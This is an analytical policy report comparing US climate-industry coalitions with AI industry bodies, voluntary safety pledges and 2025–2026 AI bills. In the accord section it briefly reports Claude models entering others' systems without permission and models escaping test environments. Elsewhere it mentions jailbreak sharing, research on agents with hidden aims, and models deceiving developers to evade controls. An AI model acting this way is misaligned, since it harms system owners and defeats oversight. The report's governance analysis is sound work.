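Kennard's clearest example is the American aluminium industry. Energy makes up about a fifth of the cost of producing the metal, and smelters can't raise their prices to cover the cost of a carbon cap because the London Metal Exchange sets the price daily. Even so, Alcoa, a founding member of USCAP, campaigned for the House bill, while its main American rival, Noranda, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico.

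Long-term contracts supplied nearly 70% of Alcoa's smelting with hydroelectric power (a figure from 2017). Noranda's only smelter, in New Madrid, Missouri, ran on electricity from a utility that relied almost entirely on coal. Foreign producers would have gained on both companies, but Alcoa could hope to take business from Noranda.

Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, also gained an advantage it hadn't expected. It opposed a renewable energy requirement that the state's voters approved in 2004, then found that the requirement hurt its biggest competitors, which ran older and less efficient gas plants, far more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 the company joined the successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

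To see whether such cases were typical, Kennard collected data on 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. She counted a firm as supporting the House bill if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated how badly the bill would hurt a firm's competitors from the share of them in areas with coal-heavy electricity or coal reserves. Missing data reduced the samples to 2,722 observations in one analysis and 531 in the other.

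Firms were more likely to support the bill if their competitors faced high costs. When either measure of competitors' costs rose by one standard deviation, the probability of supportive lobbying was about 70% higher than the base rate, though the base rate was low, so the absolute change was small. Being located in a coal-heavy area made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that companies cared more about how they would fare against rivals than about their own costs.

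Kennard calls these estimates "purely correlational". Her measure of support would count a company as a supporter even if it belonged to a trade association fighting the bill. The results can help explain why a firm would say it wanted the law and lobby on it, but they can't show how many of those firms were hedging.

Her model also suggests why corporate support can be fragile. The cleaner firm offers a legislator money in return for stricter rules, but if the legislator has almost no wish to regulate, the amount the firm is willing to offer can fall to zero. Contributions did seem to rise with the prospects of a climate bill. When the Republican senator Lindsey Graham joined the effort to write one, he raised $49,000 from electric utilities in the first quarter of 2010, after receiving nothing from them in all of 2009.

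A company with Alcoa's motive gains from a strict rule, so an environmental group can bargain with it over how quickly to cut emissions without their aims conflicting. The danger is that the company will also want barriers against new firms, as Stigler would expect. Kennard finds that incumbents are keener to support regulation when it deters new firms.

Free allowances give companies a less helpful reason to support a climate policy. *Market responses to global governance* argues that polluting firms can profit from international climate agreements when their own governments shield them from the costs. The agreement then helps keep a lax domestic policy in place. The paper's main case is the European Union's carbon market, where major firms received free allowances between 2005 and 2008. A firm that profits this way may sincerely support the market and still oppose any attempt to tighten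 it.

None of these motives easily explains why USCAP doubled its membership within months in 2007, since a company's power plants and factories take decades to replace. Companies probably also copied one another. A director who sits on several boards can tell one company why another has just joined a climate coalition, and a chief executive may not want to be the last in the industry to join.

### The Climate Leadership Council

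The Climate Leadership Council was a second attempt to ally large companies with environmental groups. It launched in February 2017 with a plan from senior Republicans, including former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz. They proposed a carbon tax starting at $40 a ton, with all the revenue returned to the public in equal payments. A family of four would get about $2,000 in the first year. The plan would also charge imports from countries without a comparable carbon price.

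In return, Congress would remove much of the EPA's authority over carbon emissions. The original plan would also have protected companies from lawsuits over their past emissions, which appealed to oil producers, but the council dropped this protection in 2019.

ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Total joined in June 2017, as did The Nature Conservancy, a former member of USCAP. In 2018 ExxonMobil earned more than $20 billion and pledged $1 million to Americans for Carbon Dividends, a group that lobbied for the plan.

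In the summer of 2021, Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, published a secret recording of Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington, who thought he was speaking to a recruiter. McCoy said that a carbon tax was not going to happen, and that supporting one gave the company a "talking point". ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said the remarks did not represent the company's position. In August the council suspended ExxonMobil's membership.

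One lobbyist's boast to a supposed recruiter is not conclusive evidence of a company's strategy, but his account makes economic sense. A company that believes a tax has no chance of passing can endorse it to deflect criticism, with little financial risk. That risk would be much greater if the tax were close to becoming law.

One reason to take USCAP's companies somewhat more seriously than the council's is that they ran a real risk of having to pay. The House passed a bill like USCAP's, and bettors gave it a substantial chance of becoming law, while Congress never came close to passing the council's tax. Legislators can learn more from a company's support when it continues after the proposal starts to look likely to pass, and more still when the company spends serious money on it.

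Unlike USCAP, which never punished any member for belonging to a hostile association, the council punished ExxonMobil, but only after Greenpeace had embarrassed both the council and the company. Total had already made a more convincing gesture by leaving the American Petroleum Institute in January 2021, partly over climate policy. It gave up some influence by leaving, and it did so without having been caught saying anything embarrassing.

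### Does voluntary action reduce the demand for law?

A company can also try to prevent regulation by doing part of what a law would require. The Pew Center's business council encouraged its members to set emission targets, which could have made a mandatory cap seem less urgent.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They recruited the activists with help from the conservation group Audubon, so the activists had some commitment to the environment. When presented with relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies, all three groups became less inclined to seek stricter regulation.

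The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. That makes sense, because if some companies stay out, a law is still useful against them, whereas a promise from the whole industry appears to deal with the problem. The Pew council was not well placed to have this effect because it recruited a few large companies from each of many industries, and most polluters stayed outside.

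In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra described such programmes as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that companies are solving the problem on their own. He doubted the usual explanation, that firms behave well to please customers, because some evidence suggests that customers care mainly about price.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reach a related conclusion with a model of a company, activists and a regulator. Without a regulator, activists who are willing to keep up a costly boycott benefit when the company can regulate itself, because they can pressure it into changing. But with a regulator, the company regulates itself to head off a law, and activists boycott it to make a law more likely. Activists would then do better if the company could not regulate itself.

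The experiments measured reactions to voluntary programmes, whereas USCAP's members publicly asked Congress for a compulsory cap. A voter who heard them would have had no reason to think that the problem was being solved without a law. The findings are more relevant to the early years of the Pew council, when a company could join without supporting any particular law. Even then, voluntary emissions cuts can be worthwhile when no law is in prospect, as was the case for most of George W. Bush's presidency. The risk is greatest when a law is close to passing and an industry-wide promise gives legislators an excuse to drop it.

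### Which concessions bought votes?

Under the two-part definition, a concession in USCAP's plan counts as capture only if industry influence produced it and it left the public worse off. This excludes a concession that won votes for a worthwhile law but includes one that only enriched members. The evidence rarely allows a firm answer, but the provisions differ a good deal.

| Provision | Did it help to win votes? | Who would have gained? |
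|---|---|---|
| Free allowances for regulated utilities | Very probably, from Democrats in coal districts | Mostly customers, if regulators enforced the rules |
| Free allowances for generators on the open market | Probably some | Owners, if officials overestimated their costs |
| Large offset limits | Probably, by holding down energy prices | Companies under the cap, their customers and sellers of offsets |
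| Cash for storing carbon from coal plants | Probably, from coal states | Utilities and coal producers |
| Allowances for early action | Little sign of it | Companies that had already cut emissions |
| Limits on EPA and state powers | Possibly | Companies that wanted a single set of rules |

Free allowances for utilities are the easiest concession to defend. Four switched votes would have defeated the House bill, and at least four Democrats would plausibly have switched if their constituents had faced the full increase in electricity prices.

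Defenders also argue that these allowances protected customers. That is true, but the government could have protected customers just as well by auctioning the allowances and sending everyone a cheque. The two methods protect different customers. Suppose a carbon price costs a household in a coal state $160 a year and a household in a hydroelectric state $40. With equal numbers of each, the auction raises enough to pay every household $100, which leaves the coal-state household $60 worse off and the other $60 better off. If the government instead gives each utility free allowances in proportion to its emissions, both households can break even. A representative from the coal state will therefore find it much easier to vote for free allowances.

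This may have made the free allowances expensive, because Congress had to apply the formula to the whole country to win a few close votes. The sponsors might have won the same votes by giving away less. The defence shows that some generosity was necessary, but not how much, because nobody knows the least each member would have accepted.

The case is weaker for generators on the open market, whose owners could have kept any surplus. USCAP itself recommended limiting their allowances to costs they could not pass on. If officials had followed that advice, the allowances would have been a reasonable concession to reduce political opposition. But if companies had persuaded officials to overestimate those costs, the excess allowances would have been a clear example of weak capture.

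The reserve for early action looks most like a benefit for members. It would have rewarded cuts made as early as 1995, but a payment in 2012 could not have caused cuts in the 1990s. There is also little sign that it won over wavering legislators, who worried about coal jobs and electricity bills. Claussen had a fair argument that companies should not suffer for having acted first, and a promise to credit early cuts can encourage more of them before a law takes effect. But that argument applies only to cuts made after companies heard the promise. For older cuts, the public would have given up valuable allowances and got nothing in return.

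Even a justified concession can last longer than it is needed. The House bill would have reduced free allowances to about 30% of the total from 2031, but European experience suggests that companies would have resisted, and ending the concession might have taken a second political fight. Carbon Market Watch's *Climate hypocrisy* (2025) reports that the European Union introduced free permits as a temporary safeguard, in case industries moved to countries with weaker climate policies. The EU has since created a carbon charge on imports to replace the free permits, yet industries are pressing to keep them as well. Carbon Market Watch is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter rules, but companies can be expected to defend a valuable benefit they are about to lose.

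Strictly speaking, USCAP captured nothing, because the House bill never became law. Even if it had, it probably would not have been a case of strong capture. Meng and Rode's figures imply that the bill would have prevented about $460 billion of climate damage. That estimate leaves out the cost of the emission cuts and would be too high if many of the offsets were bogus, but it makes it hard to argue that the public would have been better off with no law. A few provisions, especially the credit for past emission cuts, would have been plausible cases of weak capture.

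The environmental groups probably did not give too much on free allowances for utilities, given how close the House vote was. Limiting the EPA's authority was a more dangerous concession. A generous allocation would have wasted money, but the cap would still have limited emissions. If the cap had been too loose, the public would have needed the EPA's broader authority to cut emissions further, and the groups had agreed to a bargain that took much of that authority away.

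## Which bodies already bring AI developers together with nonprofits and funders?

Developers, nonprofits and foundations already work together in several AI bodies, but none of these has produced a joint plan for a law like the Blueprint from USCAP's companies and environmental groups. The Partnership on AI (PAI), founded in 2016, has companies, charities and universities as members. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers founded in 2023, manages the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that companies and philanthropists paid for jointly. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, and three of them were planning a standards body for the industry.

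| Body | Who pays | Who may join | Who votes | What members must do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Companies (53% in 2025) and philanthropy (47%) | Any company or organisation the board approves | A board with equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors | Companies contribute money every year | No published penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Companies that build or deploy frontier models at scale | A board of the members' own staff | Publish safety guidelines, review models, support research, pay for three years | No published penalty |
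| AI Safety Fund | Four companies and four philanthropic donors | Researchers apply for grants | The Meridian Institute ran it at first; the Forum does now | Grantees carry out the research | No published penalty |
| White House accord | Each company pays for its own controls | Six companies signed | Nobody, as it has no governing body | Set up four layers of controls and audits | No legal penalty |
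| Planned standards body | Not settled | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Not settled | Probably meet standards on testing, incident reports and auditors | Enforcement powers not settled |

### The Partnership on AI

Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind supported the Partnership on AI (PAI) with multi-year grants at the start. PAI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that these companies took six seats on the board and that directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy took the other six. The bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from the two groups.

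If the board decides by majority, the companies can't push a programme through against united opposition from the nonprofit directors, who in turn can't pass a demanding standard that every company dislikes. The board approves only PAI's general strategy and doesn't decide what particular projects conclude. Jerremy Holland, a director of AI research at Apple, chaired the board in 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*.

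Partnership on AI (PAI) received 53% of its 2025 revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Pew alone supplied a much larger share of the Pew Center's revenue. PAI treats its main corporate funding as a charitable gift for general use, so that a company can't pay for a particular project and then try to influence the result. The rule covers "primary" corporate funding, which leaves some room for other arrangements, such as the fund PAI and Microsoft launched in March 2025 to support a new group of AI experts. PAI has also kept seeking philanthropic money, and in May 2026 it announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a pooled fund (Partnership on AI, 2026).

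PAI has about 140 partners, most of them nonprofits, universities and research institutes. They include the American Civil Liberties Union, UNICEF, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or xAI. Several foundations are also partners, including Ford and MacArthur. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who helped establish PAI, argues for consulting civil society groups early, so that developers can address problems such as discrimination before building them into a system.

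Access Now, a digital rights group, joined with hopes of this kind and left in 2020 after about a year. On joining, Access Now had written that ethical principles could be only a first step and that governments also needed to enforce binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, Access Now gave three main reasons for leaving:

- Civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" within PAI.
- Access Now had not found that PAI changed the attitude of member companies or got them to consult civil society systematically.
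- The members disagreed so widely that PAI's publications were of little use to a group that wanted firm limits, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

The third reason is hardly specific to PAI, since any body that includes both technology companies and human rights groups will struggle to agree on a ban. VentureBeat (2020) reported that Access Now's leaders thought PAI would probably never support one. The second reason is more serious, because influencing companies was much of the point of joining. However, the letter doesn't describe specific cases, and a year is a short time to change how Google or Microsoft behaves.

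PAI's rules address a somewhat different complaint. Equal seats and unrestricted gifts make it harder for companies to control what PAI publishes, but they don't make companies act on it. A partner can help write a recommendation and then ignore it without breaking any published rule. The National Wildlife Federation apparently left USCAP because it would not endorse a finished plan with specific numbers. PAI, which Access Now left, was never going to ask companies to endorse anything that specific.

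Since then, PAI has done more work that could affect what companies do. It drew up a framework for responsible use of synthetic media (AI-generated images, audio and video), and 18 organisations that support it submitted case studies on using it. A report by NIST, the American government's standards agency, cited PAI's work on documenting the effects of large models. PAI also says it helped shape the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies and officials evidently find some of this work useful, but it is harder to tell whether any company did something costly because of it.

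### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta have joined since. It is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations, whereas PAI is a charity. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is funded by fees from member companies and does not lobby.

The Frontier Model Forum's income is small for an association of such rich companies. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members shared the 2025 figure equally, each paid about $500,000, or five times the annual dues at USCAP. The 2025 total was close to the $3.1 million that USCAP could have collected from its 31 members.

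A nonprofit could hardly qualify to join the Frontier Model Forum, because members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Membership* also requires a company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. The company needs a review process that could lead it to delay or suspend a model's release. It must also support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders, and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

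The condition that a company publicly acknowledge risk resembles the clause on climate science that Claussen negotiated in 1998. The other conditions go further than the Pew council's joint statement because they require working procedures as well as opinions. But the company still writes its own guidelines and decides when a risk is serious enough to delay a release, so it could meet every condition without ever delaying a release.

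All six directors listed in the Forum's annual report worked for member companies, at least four of them in policy or external affairs. Sending policy staff makes sense because the Forum's work is likely to influence regulation even without any lobbying. The report lists 13 issue briefs and technical reports on subjects such as biological risk, security and outside assessments. A legislator who needs a definition of a dangerous model may well start with one of these documents, because few people outside the companies have comparable experience.

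One brief, from March 2025, proposes three levels of disclosure for companies' tests for biological risk: some information would go to the public, some only to trusted experts, and some to nobody outside the company. There is good reason to restrict some details, since they could help someone who wants to make a weapon. However, companies also have commercial reasons to keep embarrassing results private, and only companies sit on the board that oversees the Forum's work. A consumer group or an independent biologist with a vote might choose to restrict the same information, but the public would have more reason to trust that decision.

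The Forum's most practical achievement is probably the voluntary agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share warnings about flaws in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since shared information, including collections of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers too. A company that tells its rivals about a jailbreak they haven't yet discovered makes everyone a little safer and loses little by doing so.

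Members have also used the Forum against commercial rivals. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes how the three companies use it to share information about distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the companies object when outsiders, especially in China, distil their models in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

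The companies argue that copies could lack safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping someone create a deadly pathogen. They also stand to gain financially from preventing copying. American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit, according to a person familiar with the findings. In Yandle's terms, the companies are both the Baptists, who make the moral case, and the bootleggers, who profit. This doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but a member has a strong financial reason to share information about copying and no such reason to report that its own model failed a test.

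### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest case of companies and foundations funding the same work. It started in October 2023 with more than $10 million, and the Frontier Model Forum now puts the total at $12 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists four companies as donors (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic backers (Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations). Packard was also one of the foundations that had earlier pushed environmental groups to prioritize climate change.

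The AI Safety Fund's first administrator was the Meridian Institute, which had run USCAP's private talks in 2006. When OpenAI announced the fund, the plan was for an advisory committee to support Meridian's work. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund.

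The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, which the Forum announced in December 2025. If the fund totaled $12 million, at most $2.8 million is left. The Forum intends to spend the rest on narrow research projects that address urgent gaps.

One early grant helped SecureBio, a research group, create the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with original photographs, that measures how well a model can help a scientist with practical problems in virus research. A model that scores high might also help someone dangerous. The second round drew over 100 competing proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists among the grantees Apollo Research, which is building tools to detect AI agents that pursue hidden aims, and the University of Illinois, which is studying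 the cybersecurity risks of agents that can use computers.

Meridian's closure left the grants with an organisation whose board members come from the companies that make frontier models, and some grantees design tests for those models. Researchers who hope for a second grant therefore have some reason not to embarrass the companies. There is no sign that any have avoided doing so for this reason, and several of the funded projects could easily produce results that the companies would dislike. The philanthropic donors could reduce the risk by asking an outside body to choose the remaining projects, as Meridian did at first. Because so little money is left, this matters more for any successor fund than for this one.

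### The pledges of 2026

The most ambitious promises came from companies acting outside both bodies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but differed on how large a role the federal government should have.

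In September Amodei publicly asked AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator inside a company can learn things that would never appear in a published report, but how much the public gains depends on the terms. Evaluators whom the company chooses, pays and can stop from publishing are paid advisers. They are closer to inspectors if they can publish without permission and keep their access after an unflattering report. The two companies also made their pledges separately, so no other member can vote to enforce them.

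The White House accord covers more companies. On 29 September President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is two pages long and describes four layers of control that each company should have:

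1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are put right.

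Real incidents supported the concern about models breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their models getting out of test environments.

Under the accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, outside auditors would judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and an auditor confirms that it does, the developer passes even if the other 10% are enough to cause serious damage. Such an audit would still catch broken controls, such as a test environment that models can escape from, more reliably than weak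 ones.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that the accord was in many ways a positive step but left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Bill Gates had said a few days before the signing that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

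Mark Zuckerberg replied that the leaders of every major American lab had now committed to several layers of audits and reviews, and that this should give people more confidence in the technology. The companies also promised to adopt the controls whether or not a law required them, and accepted that writing them into law might eventually make sense.

The participation that Zuckerberg praised could also weaken demand for a law, as industry-wide environmental programmes did in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. The accord leaves room for legislation, but legislators who don't want to act can cite its six signatures, and the president has already treated the promise as an alternative to new rules.

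No nonprofit or foundation signed the accord. Unlike the members of the Pew council, the companies made their promises directly to a government. A later administration could perhaps use those promises as a starting point for a law, although the accord gives officials no power to check whether the companies are keeping them.

### The planned standards body

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on 15 September. The talks had begun before Amodei's public appeal, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's later article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, cited people familiar with the plan who said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

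Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. This could fill a gap in the accord, since auditors could use a common standard to judge whether a company's controls were strong enough.

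The companies modelled their proposed AI body on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the business. The AI body would have no government oversight, and the companies have not decided what it could do to a member that broke the rules. Unless the law required membership, a developer that expected to fail a test could leave and release its model anyway.

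The companies can reply that they first sought a body with federal oversight, but the idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. That is some evidence of good faith, although it comes from anonymous sources who may well favour the companies. It is also hard to tell how strongly the companies pushed for the idea. A company risks little by backing an oversight plan that the White House is unlikely to accept, as ExxonMobil's lobbyist understood about the carbon tax.

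Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, joined Gates in criticising the idea that AI companies could police themselves. Stigler would also have worried about newcomers, because three of the leading developers would write the tests that their competitors might have to pass. Google could easily afford a $20 million test that might put a start-up out of business. But exempting small companies could defeat the purpose of testing, because a start-up's model can be as dangerous as Google's. Reserving seats for smaller developers and independent experts would help distinguish necessary tests from those that mainly keep rivals out.

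If AI developers control the body that licenses their auditors, an auditor known for harsh reports could lose its licence as well as its clients. The founders could avoid this by giving licensing decisions to people whom no developer employs.

### Which is closest to the climate bodies?

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent to the Pew Center's business council. Both are groups of large companies that publicly accepted that a problem was serious and agreed on general principles, without having to support any particular law. Both also produced or helped produce technical reports that policymakers could use. The statement that the Forum does not lobby also resembles Claussen's 1998 letter, although the Forum's members have their own lobbyists.

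The important difference is who was in charge. Claussen's budget came from Pew rather than from the companies, so she could recruit them, set expectations for them and invite their opponents to dinner. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board made up of the companies he convenes, and those companies pay for everything except the philanthropists' share of the research fund. In that respect the Forum is closer to the Global Climate Coalition, which also relied on members' dues, though the two had opposite attitudes to the evidence of risk.

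The Partnership on AI is more like the Pew Center itself, with its own staff and publications and a good deal of foundation money. Its board seats are split equally, a formal protection that the Pew Center's published terms did not mention. But companies provide about half of its income, its members range from a bank to a furniture company, and Anthropic is not among them, so it is badly placed to negotiate the details of rules for four or five frontier developers.

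None of these bodies closely resembles USCAP, whose environmental groups bargained with companies over numbers worth billions of dollars. PAI also has both nonprofits and companies as members, but it hasn't had to settle anything of that value. The Forum's directors could bargain over safety thresholds with a real effect on their businesses, but they would be bargaining only with each other. The accord involved the president and most of the leading American developers, but it contains no thresholds, and no outside group had to agree to it.

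The planned standards body would come closest to USCAP in its stakes, since a standard that delayed a model's release by three months could cost a developer a great deal. However, reports name only the three companies as its planners. Nonprofits could comment on a draft, but they would lack the main leverage that environmental groups had inside USCAP, which was the ability to refuse to sign. A safety group that wanted to offer developers something in return for mandatory testing, such as a single national rule in place of many state ones, would have to approach them one at a time or go through legislators.

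## How have AI developers and safety groups bargained over legislation?

AI developers and safety groups have seldom negotiated a bill directly. Each side has mostly had to decide whether to support bills written by legislators or a single company. California passed the first major law on frontier models in 2025, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed making similar duties national in return for preempting state laws. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, so they are better evidence of what each side would accept than of how well the rules would work.

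### California's law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

Before writing SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener tried to pass a stricter bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 before it passed.

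Wiener's main concession was to let companies write their own safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The Frontier Model Forum already asked its members for something close to this, so complying probably required little change from them. But the Forum has published no penalty for members that ignore their own guidelines, whereas California can fine them.

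New York and Illinois then passed laws similar to SB 53 but with some tougher terms. Both require incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois also requires outside audits. Skocpol faulted environmental groups for never asking whether to pass a weak climate law and strengthen it later. SB 53 is some evidence that this approach can work, although other states did the strengthening.

The people who work on these laws move easily between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Two of the report's other writers went to the foundation Coefficient Giving, and another went to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves are unsurprising because few people understand frontier AI law well. Still, someone assessing a law may hope to work for a company it regulates, though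 nothing suggests that this affected the report.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which dealt with outside checks on AI systems. State Senator Josh Becker has since proposed a more expensive bill, which would make major developers spend a set percentage of their research budgets on safety and have an independent party verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, each percentage point would be $100 million. USCAP's members had to agree on numbers of this kind, but no law has yet set one for AI developers.

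A state bill can also fail for reasons that no developer controls. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed a bill requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia unseated a state senator that June and plans to try again.

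### A pact between OpenAI and a children's group

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, came closest to a direct bargain. They had proposed rival California ballot measures on child safety and AI, and in January 2026 they combined the two measures into one.

Ballot measures suit this sort of deal because the sponsors write the text themselves and have good reason to compromise. If they do not, each must pay for a campaign against the other, and voters may reject both measures. A safety group that only comments on a company's draft has no comparable threat.

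After its pact with the company, Common Sense Media still joined others in telling the Senate, in a September letter, that AI companies could not be trusted to set the rules on public safety. A group can evidently bargain with a developer over one subject and oppose it on another. This is easier when the agreement is narrow. EDF and NRDC had less freedom in USCAP, where one agreement covered all of climate policy.

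### Federal duties in exchange for state powers

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made most of the duties in the state laws national. It would also have required each large developer to have a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, check its compliance and judge whether its safeguards were adequate every six months.

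In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law that specifically regulated AI model development. They could still have regulated how companies sold AI systems and how people used them.

The draft would have weakened the rules in some states. New York developers now have 72 hours to report an incident, but under the draft they would usually have had 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that the draft's list of reportable incidents left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws cover.

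Preemption would also have hurt groups that had little to gain from the safety duties. According to Trahan's office, it would have overridden a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). An audit for biological risk would not address the copyright or privacy concerns of people who care about that law.

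The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote against the freeze, predicting that the industry would use it in court to get other state rules struck down. The White House did not help the draft either, as it had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Opponents of preemption had shown their strength in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

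Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a prominent safety group, rejected the draft and also ran advertisements against Trahan. The policy writer Anton Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the ads attacked preemption, linked it to murders and school shootings, and left out the draft's safety provisions. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft, so this is a critic's description of the ads. Still, they were a harsh way to treat a Democrat who was offering mandatory audits of frontier developers.

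### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It went to two House committees.

The bill places more requirements on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish a report when it releases one. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years also needs a published safety plan and an annual audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending have to keep a licensed verifier for continuing assessment.

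The penalties are large enough to matter to a company with revenue of $5 billion a year, or about $13.7 million a day. An ordinary fine can reach $1 million per violation per day, about 7% of daily revenue. Defying an emergency order can cost up to $10 million a day, nearly three-quarters of daily revenue, and a wilful violation is a crime.

The standard verifiers apply is looser than it sounds. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. A regulator who considered a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable would reject it. The developer would also supply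 most of the benefit forecasts, and it has every reason to be optimistic.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding. The developer could then demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

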